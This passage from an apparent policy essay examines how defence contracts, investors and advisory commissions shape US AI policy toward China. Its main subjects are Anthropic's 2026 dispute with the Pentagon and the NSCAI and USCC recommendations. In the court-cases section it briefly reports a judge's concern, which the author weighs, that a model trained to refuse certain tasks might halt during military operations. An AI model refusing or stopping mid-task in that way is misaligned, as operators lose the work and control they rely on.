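An incident channel would not directly cancel any drone orders or software licences. It might reduce sales indirectly if Congress concluded that China had become less dangerous and cut the defence budget, but past experience suggests that such cuts require a much bigger change. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and American arms makers prospered for most of the next three decades. Deep cuts came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told about two dozen contractors over dinner to expect a lasting fall in military spending. Mergers later reduced dozens of companies to five large ones, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts.

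Limits on frontier models would not directly reduce most of these sales either. According to 6ix, an executive said on Palantir's November call that the defence contractor L3Harris had adapted an open model to its own data in less than 48 hours. The executive said the adapted model did better than the frontier model L3Harris had been using and cut costs by 95 per cent. These results were preliminary, and Palantir chose them to impress investors. But if customers can get such gains from existing models, Palantir could keep growing for some time during a pause, and might attract companies that had been waiting for the next model. Anduril's drones do not need new frontier models, and the orders Scale AI would lose come from the labs, not the Pentagon.

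A pause could still hurt Palantir's shareholders. At $430 billion, the company was worth about 50 times its expected 2026 revenue, which means investors were counting on AI to spread through the economy very quickly. In his letter to investors that quarter, Karp wrote that every industry would "either be remade or set briskly aside". If limits on AI development made that prediction less believable, the share price could fall sharply even while sales rose. Executives who own many shares might oppose a pause even if it did not harm the company's customers.

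For Anduril, the general level of tension matters more than any rule about models. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, wrote that few venture investors were interested in defence when the company began in 2017, and that the geopolitical and technological challenges facing the United States and its allies had since changed this (Chowdhry, 2026, *Anduril Raises $5 Billion Series H At $61 Billion Valuation*). A lasting reconciliation with China could make those investors lose interest again. They showed no sign of expecting a reconciliation when they put $5 billion into Anduril on 13 May 2026, the week Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start talking about AI.

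## What military contracts mean to the frontier labs

Unlike Anduril, the frontier labs could survive without military customers, because they earn nearly all their money from businesses, programmers, subscribers and advertisers. Even so, between January 2024 and July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI all opened their models to the American military or dropped rules against working for it.

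### How the labs entered military work

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned using its models for "military and warfare". The company replaced this with a narrower rule against developing weapons or harming people, which allowed work such as cybersecurity. In December 2024 it joined Anduril to help American forces detect and stop hostile drones. The two companies cited an accelerating race between the United States and China to lead in AI when they announced the project.

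A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies, inside Palantir's software and on Amazon servers that could hold secret material. Around the same time, Meta, whose licence for its free Llama models forbade military use, made an exception for US agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It argued that democracies would benefit if American open models beat Chinese ones. Three days before Meta's change, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a chatbot on an older Llama model despite the ban.

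In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague defended the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. A former employee, Vanessa Moran, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the company's turn to military work had made her "despondent", and she later resigned.

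The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each, with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, it had obligated just under $2 million of the possible $200 million.

The labs adopted the race narrative at about the time they began working for the military, as their critics would expect. But the contracts were worth so little that sales alone can hardly explain the change. The labs also had to justify military work to employees who disliked it, and an appeal to democracy and competition with China was probably their most persuasive argument.

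### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was the first lab to fall out with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the resulting lawsuits in San Francisco, set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic later built a special version for them, Claude Gov. The company obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

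Anthropic let these customers use Claude for purposes it forbade to the public, including offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without human control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

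In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on combat use without human control. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was too unreliable for such combat use, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI made much more intrusive monitoring possible.

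The government argued that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that a company could decline the Pentagon's business but could not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, he had good reason to object, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two limits.

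The dispute over American law and contracts also bears on a possible agreement with China. If Washington and Beijing agreed to require human approval of every target, and Congress wrote that into law, autonomous attacks would no longer be a "lawful use". Labs that had accepted the Pentagon's clause would not need to renegotiate, and Anthropic would lose nothing because it already refuses such work.

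### The government's measures

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he might label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

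Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a Pentagon contractor, from renting Anthropic the computers it depends on. The government later narrowed the ban to the use of Anthropic's products on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

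Other agencies followed within days. Scott Bessent, who later negotiated the AI incident channel with China, announced that the Treasury was ending its use of Claude. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that a former CIA director and several retired military leaders protested that the label existed to keep out companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow.

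Some officials still seem to have wanted a deal. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Michael emailed Amodei saying he thought they were "very close".

### The court cases

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, which sent Anthropic to two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, without giving the company a proper chance to respond. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under her final order the Pentagon may still choose another supplier, but it cannot bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

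The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the label under the second law. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing the "relatively contained" risk of financial harm to one company against the needs of a military at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

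The two rulings conflict less on the facts than they seem to. Lin was right that Anthropic had no way to disable Claude in a Pentagon system. A model that has learned to refuse certain tasks could still fail at a bad moment without any interference from Anthropic. But every lab's models carry that risk, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models.

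On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would let the Pentagon punish American companies for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The second label remains in force.

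### The letter to Air Force contractors and its reversal

The Pentagon began removing Claude while the cases were still in court. Its chief information officer first ordered the removal in March and sent a nearly identical memo on 2 April, a week after Lin suspended the measures. Breaking Defense found that the second memo left out the words "unacceptable supply chain risk". Contractors passed the order down to their suppliers. General Atomics, which makes military drones, told its suppliers to review their orders and comply (*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic*, 2026).

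In a letter on 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, four weeks before the Pentagon's own deadline. Compliance was difficult because companies buy software from one another and may not know which programs rely on Claude. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reported that within a month of the letter, the contractors heard that they could disregard the instruction for the time being.

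The same article reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had kept using Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, despite the ban. NSA officials argued they needed it to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, and the government was testing whether the model could break into foreign networks. A former official said giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". Officials were thus using the threat from foreign rivals to defend a company the government had declared a security risk.

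The reversal gave contractors more time but did not restore Anthropic's position. By September, the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon expected to move the rest by October and was introducing other developers' models, tuned for military use.

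### What Anthropic's rivals did

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models to classified networks on the day Trump banned Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons. These sound like the two limits Hegseth had refused to accept from Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Without the full text of the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI won the same limits in milder language or accepted weaker ones.

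Google, Nvidia and SpaceX (xAI's parent company) also signed agreements for classified networks that spring, according to the Bulletin. As Hegseth had told Amodei, the Pentagon had many other suppliers. A lab that refuses a military use on its own loses the work to a competitor and may not prevent the use. An agreement that bound every lab would remove this disadvantage, so a lab with Anthropic's views has a commercial reason to want one.

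Employees and trade groups were more willing to take Anthropic's side. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and about 100 at OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the same demands, and some of them filed a brief in court. The Clearinghouse's records show that four trade associations also filed in support of Anthropic. One was CCIA, which had argued in 2021 that antitrust bills would endanger national security. It now opposed the Pentagon because its members feared similar treatment.

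### How the contracts compare with revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November. If the Pentagon had paid the entire $200 million in that quarter, the payment would have been about 1.2 per cent of revenue. Spread evenly over the agreement's two years, the money would come to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 per cent of that revenue.

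The award mattered more when Anthropic won it. The company's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so the contract's full ceiling would have equalled 14 per cent of that. The contract is now trivial by comparison because the rest of the business grew twelvefold in a year.

Google's award was tiny from the start, at about 0.06 per cent of its parent company's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. xAI is a partial exception because of SpaceX. In April 2025 the Space Force expected to pay SpaceX about $5.9 billion for launches over several years, nearly 30 times the ceiling of xAI's agreement.

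The ceiling excludes sales to other companies that serve the government. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the government's measures stood, it could lose half to all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It also said it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue under those measures. The growth rates in its November filing imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months, so the full year should bring in at least $50 billion. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the loss would be about 6 per cent of that total.

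Anthropic had a reason to make that estimate large, since it was asking a judge for urgent help. Its revenue then rose by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, while the Pentagon was removing Claude. The estimate may still have been right, because Lin had suspended the broadest measures and revenue might have grown even faster if the Pentagon had not acted. But the growth shows that a lab can prosper after losing most of its classified work. Michigan Public reported a surge in consumer downloads of Claude just as Anthropic was losing partnerships with defence contractors, so refusing the Pentagon may even have won it some customers.

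The following table compares the Pentagon agreement with Anthropic's other stakes.

| Stake | Amount | Multiple of the Pentagon ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement of July 2025 | Up to $200 million | 1 |
| Revenue that Anthropic feared losing in 2026 | "Multiple billions" | At least 10 |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 85 |
| Future spending commitments | About $895 billion | About 4,500 |
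| Reported valuation in spring 2026 | About $965 billion | About 4,800 |

### Investors, computing power and the lead over competitors

A funding round reported by Particle News valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Soon afterwards, the company announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its share-listing documents (Anthropic, 2026). At that valuation, a 1 per cent fall would cost shareholders nearly $10 billion, almost 50 times the most the Pentagon might have paid the company.

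Investors had reason to worry mainly about what the government could forbid. In June 2026, US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). More than 30 people from industry and universities asked the administration to release a model, citing international competition and the need to repair weak networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*). The government later lifted the restriction. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order.

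Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also raised doubts about the company's priorities. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this duty, particularly after the dispute.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which gives it a much stronger reason to resist limits on development than any military contract does. That is almost 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can pay only if sales keep growing or its suppliers let it out of some contracts, so a pause that stopped this growth could be disastrous. Slower development might be tolerable, because Anthropic could use the same computers to run existing models for more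 customers instead of training new ones.

The labs also have to protect their lead. American experts estimate that China is six months or less behind in the most advanced models, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance*. If American labs stopped improving their models for a year and Chinese developers did not, the Chinese would catch up within about six months, and customers would have less reason to pay American prices. Some are already switching to Chinese models. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* reported that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has used them to hold down its costs, and that the American start-up Cursor built its latest coding model on one. A lab that could accept a slowdown in both countries might therefore oppose one that China could evade.

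Meta has a different stake in China. Beijing blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies pay to advertise on them to people abroad. In its annual report for 2024, Meta put this revenue at $18.35 billion, or 11 per cent of its total, and warned that trade disputes and geopolitical tension could reduce it. Some Asian exporters did cut their spending on American advertising in spring 2025, as Washington prepared to end a tariff exemption for small parcels. Meta would therefore gain from calmer trade relations, although it invoked competition with China when it opened Llama to the military.

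### Whether the contracts shape the labs' views

Even a small military contract could change a lab's outlook, because people who work closely with the armed forces may come to see China as the armed forces do. Classified work requires staff with security clearances, who hear about foreign threats that they cannot discuss with outsiders. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, on its board in June 2024. The Bulletin reported that the Army has sworn in four technology executives as officers, including Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Andrew Bosworth of Meta.

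Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence against a strong version of this view. It refused the Pentagon's terms even though it had a top-secret clearance and had worked with the security agencies for two years. Amodei's belief that democracies must stay ahead of China is also unlikely to have come from the contracts, since he published his essay on an "entente" a month before the Palantir deal. Lab leaders also proposed a slowdown in 2026 despite Pentagon agreements.

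Access to officials better explains why the labs wanted the work. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1, which makes sense only if they expected something other than revenue. Anthropic also spent heavily on free help for national security agencies using Mythos to secure critical software. The Bulletin found that nine AI companies with Pentagon ties, including several labs, increased their defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million a year over a decade. That is a small sum for such companies, and it gets them meetings with the people who write the rules.

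Anthropic's contract and clearance did not protect it from Hegseth's ban, and the contract gave him the occasion for it. Anthropic's model Mythos helped more, because the NSA did not want to lose it, but in June the government restricted foreign access to the model. Officials who depend on a lab's product may grant the lab exceptions, but others may want to control the product because it is so powerful.

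The government has power over the labs far beyond its contracts with them. It can restrict exports, review models before release, threaten to take control of production and frighten away a company's other customers. This gives the labs a reason to stay close to the administration's position on China, whatever that position is. A lab takes a risk by calling for restraint while officials talk about winning a race, and it would take a similar risk by attacking an agreement between Trump and Xi.

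Some executives already avoid criticising the government in public. In August 2026 officials told the largest labs that the government would review their new models for certain dangers but would exempt open models, including Chinese ones. *U.S. military wants AI dominance* reports that a senior executive said this policy made no sense, but would not be named for fear of angering the administration. If the labs opposed an agreement that Trump supported, they would probably do so in private meetings and anonymous remarks.

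## Whether commercial interests shaped the advisory commissions

A few industry figures have had a formal way to influence policy, as members of advisory commissions. The NSCAI and the USCC both made recommendations that bear on détente. The NSCAI, whose members included executives from four large technology companies, opposed a ban on autonomous weapons but wanted talks with China. The USCC, which had far fewer members from the industry, called for a crash programme to build AGI.

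### Who sat on the NSCAI

Congress created the NSCAI in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The law told the commission to consider how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage" in AI, so staying ahead was the aim before Eric Schmidt or any other member joined. The commission had a planned budget of $5 million a year and a staff of 26, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021).

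Senior members of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary chose one. NSCAI's published list shows that both parties picked people from the industry. Mac Thornberry, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Schmidt. The committee's senior Democrat, Adam Smith, nominated Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Other Republicans chose Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business. James Mattis, then defence secretary, chose Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google Cloud.

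Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, denied that the technology industry dominated it. He told WIRED that most of the 15 members came from outside the industry and that the staff had consulted hundreds of companies and academics, as well as allied governments. He was right about the membership if "the industry" means large technology companies, since only Catz, Jassy, Moore and Horvitz worked for one and Schmidt had recently left one.

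Five of the other ten had commercial ties of a different kind. Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist, and Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund. William Mark led a division of SRI International, a non-profit that does contract research for the Pentagon. Katharina McFarland was a consultant at a firm that advises defence suppliers, and Robert Work, the vice-chairman, was a director of the arms maker Raytheon. Counting them, ten of the 15 had ties to organisations that sold technology to the government, or that invested in or advised the sellers.

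### Schmidt's investments and the lawsuit over secrecy

Commissioners had to file ethics forms, but the public could not see them. Winters (2022) wrote in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt's 38-page form was far longer than the other members' and that the government withheld all of it.

In October 2022, CNBC used a commercial database to identify some of his investments. Five months after his appointment, he invested in Beacon, a start-up that used AI to manage freight. CNBC counted over 50 AI investments by him and entities linked to him during his chairmanship. Many were made through venture capital firms that he only partly financed, so he may not have chosen them himself. He also backed Rebellion Defense, a start-up that sold AI to the military and stood to benefit directly if the Pentagon bought more of it.

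CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rule, and his spokesperson said he had complied with all of them. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, called the investments "absolutely a conflict of interest" but "technically legal". He said Schmidt could have published his holdings or stopped investing in AI while he ran the commission.

Not all of Schmidt's financial interests favoured confrontation with China. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* describes personal and business connections he pursued there while warning Americans about Chinese AI. They include a $17 million investment his private foundation made in 2019. An investor with money in both countries might well lose from a complete break between them.

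The commission also met in secret for its first year, during which it received more than 100 briefings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued in September 2019 after its requests for records and access to meetings failed. In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was a government agency and had to release records on request. In June 2020, he ruled that it also had to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers.

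Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reported that members approved all 35 recommendations before them at the commission's first public meeting that July. The lawsuit opened the commission's meetings to the public for its last 15 months, but the working groups had already been meeting privately for more than a year.

### What the NSCAI wanted the government to buy

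The final report of March 2021 ran to 756 pages. According to WIRED and VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, its main advice on spending and procurement was to:

- invest $40 billion to expand AI research and open it to more people, which the commission called a "modest down payment";
- keep doubling federal spending on AI research until it reached $32 billion in 2026;
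- give chipmakers a large tax credit, to keep American chipmaking two generations ahead of China's;
- build a Pentagon platform for AI projects that would rent computing power and storage from approved cloud companies;
- use commercial AI throughout the Pentagon to automate office work.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sold cloud services, so the fourth item would have helped them. Moore and Horvitz abstained from two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. VentureBeat mentioned no abstention by Catz or Jassy, whose companies wanted the same business. But Amazon's cloud division already took in about $45 billion in 2020, so federal research money spread over several years and many recipients would have mattered more to small AI companies of the kind Schmidt was backing.

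The commission made its advice easy to adopt by publishing draft laws for Congress and draft orders for the president with its report. At an event in September 2021, Schmidt praised his staff's idea of writing "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass". In 2010, he had told an audience that Americans did not realise "how much the laws are written by lobbyists".

The commission counted 19 of its own recommendations in the defence act that Congress approved in December 2020, before the commission's final report was out. One had the Pentagon use an existing exchange scheme to bring in staff from technology companies. Another made the head of the Joint AI Center, which bought AI from commercial suppliers, report directly to the deputy defence secretary. CNBC found that some of the commission's wording passed into law unchanged, and that the defence act for fiscal year 2023 set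 aside $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations.

Congress also gave chipmakers a 25 per cent tax credit in the CHIPS Act of 2022. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* credits Schmidt and people who acted for him with a major role in that law, and finds that his investments could benefit from it. But chipmakers, both parties and the Pentagon had wanted something similar, and a chip shortage had just closed car factories. The commission had much less success with research funding. The Biden administration asked for $1.7 billion for civilian AI research in 2022, about a twentieth of what the commission wanted the government to spend in 2026.

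In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded cloud contracts with a combined ceiling of $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four companies that had executives on the commission. The awards are weak evidence that commercial interests shaped the commission's advice, because the Pentagon had been planning a $10 billion cloud contract before the commission first met and had few other American companies large enough to choose from.

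The commission, a public body whose 15 members were chosen by politicians, closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private non-profit that depended on a single donor, his own fund. Its staff was much the same as the commission's, with more than a dozen people moving across. Bajraktari became its chief executive, and Work and Thornberry took advisory roles.

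### What the NSCAI said about arms limits and talks

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, the NSCAI opposed a global treaty banning autonomous weapons for three main reasons. Governments had discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Inspectors could check compliance only by reading the code inside foreign weapons, which no army would allow. And Russia and China would probably break their commitments while the United States and its allies kept theirs.

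The commission also opposed requiring a person to approve every step of an attack. It held that once a commander had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could do the rest by itself. In 2026 Scott Bessent's two descriptions of what Trump and Xi had agreed differed on much the same point.

BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* reports that Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called the report "shocking and frightening" and predicted that it would lead to grave violations of international law. The commission replied that properly tested weapons under a commander's authority could comply with the laws of war, and might kill fewer civilians by identifying targets more accurately. It also said that governments might later regulate particular kinds of autonomous weapon if they could verify compliance.

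In the same chapter, the commission warned of accidental war. Armies might rush untested systems into use, and two such systems could react to each other faster than their commanders could follow. The commission therefore wanted the United States to state publicly that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. It admitted that nobody could verify these promises but thought they would still help, because a government has less reason to automate its launch decisions if it believes its rivals have not automated theirs.

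The commission also wanted regular talks with China about crisis stability, meaning how to keep a confrontation from becoming a war neither side wants. American and Russian officials already had such a forum, but China had for nearly a decade resisted American attempts to set one up. The commission noticed growing Chinese interest in discussing military AI and wanted diplomats and defence officials to make use of that interest.

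| Measure | What the NSCAI advised in 2021 | What the US and China have announced since |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | State the policy and press Russia and China to match it | Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024 |
| Talks on crisis stability | Set up a regular US–China security dialogue that covers AI | A meeting on AI in 2024 and a new AI dialogue in 2026 |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous weapons | Work towards an agreement modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet one on incidents at sea | A channel for AI incidents, but no published rules for weapons |
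| Escalation tripwires | Agree to build in stops that only a person can override | Nothing |
| Verification | Research ways to check a weapon without exposing its secrets | Nothing |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Oppose it | Nothing in writing; Bessent described a spoken agreement on human involvement |

Some of these ideas came from arms control experts. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, reported that they met the commission's representatives in November 2020 to argue for human control of nuclear decisions, tripwires, and talks with both Russia and China. The final report included all of these proposals in some form. According to VentureBeat, the commission also called for a standing high-level dialogue with China on emerging technology, where the two governments could air grievances and look for ways to cooperate on problems such as climate change.

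The chapter shows that a commission with many industry members could support some kinds of détente. But none of the measures it wanted to start immediately would have stopped an American company from selling anything. The commission accepted an unverifiable promise about nuclear launch, yet cited the lack of verification as a reason to reject a ban on autonomous weapons. It treated the two differently because the promise required no change, since the United States already left nuclear launch to the president, while a ban would have taken away weapons that the Pentagon wanted and companies hoped to build.

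Commercial interest could explain that choice. A ban might have taken business from Rebellion Defense and other companies that Schmidt or Louie could have backed. But the US government had opposed a ban before the commission existed, and the chapter explicitly endorsed existing policy. A commission of generals and former diplomats might have reached the same conclusion.

The dialogue also had a competitive purpose. If Russia and China refused to make the nuclear promise, the commission wanted Washington to lead an international campaign condemning them.

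### The USCC's call for an AGI programme

Congress set up the USCC in October 2000, while it was debating whether to normalise trade with China. Commissioner Mike Kuiken explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress wanted the commission to monitor both Beijing and the executive branch. The party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its 12 members for two-year terms. The law requires it to report on how trade with China affects American security, so it would probably produce more warnings than proposals for cooperation whoever its members were. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the commission's stance on China as generally hardline.

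The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The USCC wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between federal agencies and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, rather than set up a secret government laboratory like those that developed the first atomic bombs.

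It also asked the defence secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can give an order one of two priority ratings. A supplier must fill a DO order before ordinary commercial orders, and a DX order before both. The rating also passes down the supply chain, so a manufacturer with a DX order can claim priority from its parts suppliers. In 2007 the Pentagon used the DX rating to speed up production of mine-resistant vehicles for troops in Iraq.

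Suppose Nvidia had promised 10,000 processors to a cloud company and the AGI programme then placed a DX order for another 10,000. If Nvidia could not fill both orders on time, the cloud company would have to wait. A lab inside the programme would get scarce chips ahead of its competitors, and a lab outside it might have to delay its next model. The same rule could apply to transformers and generators. A company's view of the proposal would depend heavily on whether it expected a contract.

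The recommendation contained nothing about safety or agreeing on limits with Beijing. It is harder to reconcile with pacing than any of the two commissions' other advice, because a government cannot easily race to acquire a technology while negotiating to slow its development.

### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the 12 commissioners, gave the plainest justification when he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese "extremely seriously". *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) contains the remark but no evidence for it.

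The commission's full report offers little more evidence of a Chinese state project to build AGI. Its 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend the American programme. The report documents that China wants to lead the world in AI and depend less on foreign technology, but neither goal amounts to a state project to build AGI. China's published plans do not describe such a project either, and concentrate on spreading AI through industry.

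Critics also noted that the report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. They faulted its definition of AGI, which begins with systems "as good as or better than" people and ends with systems that would beat the sharpest minds at every task, a much higher standard. A programme using that definition would have no clear test of success. Critics also feared that an American crash programme would persuade China to start one.

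Other readers replied that these mistakes did not matter much. They argued that AGI could transform the balance of power even if the commission's staff confused product names, and that a plan Beijing published in 2017 reveals little about what its leaders privately wanted in 2024. Both points are fair, but they support uncertainty about China's intentions, and Helberg spoke as if he were sure. The commission did receive classified briefings, and it sends Congress a classified annex when it sees fit, so it may have had secret evidence of a Chinese project, though the public report does not claim any.

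### Jacob Helberg and the Hill and Valley Forum

When the USCC called for the programme, Helberg was a venture capital investor and a senior adviser to Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive. His husband, Keith Rabois, worked at Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. Helberg suggested to Reuters that faster permits for data centres might be one way for government and industry to work together, a change most of the AI industry would have welcomed.

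Palantir had less to gain than his title suggests. It doesn't train frontier models, so most of the money would have gone to labs and cloud companies. Palantir might have won contracts to connect the resulting systems to military data, but it could earn money from that work without AGI. Its chief technology officer later complained that the industry thought about AGI too much. OpenAI was a more obvious beneficiary because it needed far more computing power than it could then pay for.

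Helberg also held his views before Palantir hired him as an adviser in 2023. In *The Wires of War* (2021), he described a struggle between democracies and authoritarian states for control of technology. Palantir is therefore more likely to have chosen him partly for his views than to have given them to him.

Helberg also had influence beyond his vote. In 2023 he and two venture capitalists, Delian Asparouhov and Christian Garrett, founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings legislators together with technology executives and investors in Washington. Early on, Helberg used these connections to build support for a law, passed in April 2024, that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. Executives who disagreed about trade with China could all use the forum to meet legislators. Speakers at its 2025 meeting included both Karp and Jensen Huang of Nvidia,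 who was then trying to sell more chips to China.

Trump nominated Helberg to a senior economic post at the State Department in December 2024, and the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. Two months later he launched Pax Silica, a partnership with allied governments to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things that AI needs. It aims to reduce dependence on China, in keeping with the argument of his book.

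### What happened to the proposal

Congress never created the AGI programme. Eric Schmidt, who had urged Congress to spend far more on AI when he chaired the NSCAI, argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy* four months after the USCC's report. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission gives scientists AI tools, data and government computers to speed up research in fields such as energy, and does not aim to win a race to AGI.

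The commission had much more success with its second recommendation in 2024, which called for ending the duty-free exemption for imported parcels worth less than $800. Trump ended it for Chinese goods in May 2025. One of the commissioners, Kimberly Glas, ran the trade association for American textile makers, which had campaigned for this change because cheap Chinese clothing arrived in those parcels. Her members had a more direct stake in the parcel rule than Palantir had in AGI.

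The USCC's next report put more weight on quantum computing and called for a large national initiative on it, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). By then Helberg had gone to the State Department. In March 2026, USCC's working paper *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the commission's definition of AGI but placed China's advantage in its factories, which use AI, collect data from it and then improve it. The paper argued that this cycle might give China a lead even if the United States kept the best chips. This claim is more specific than Helberg's and agrees much better with China's own plans.

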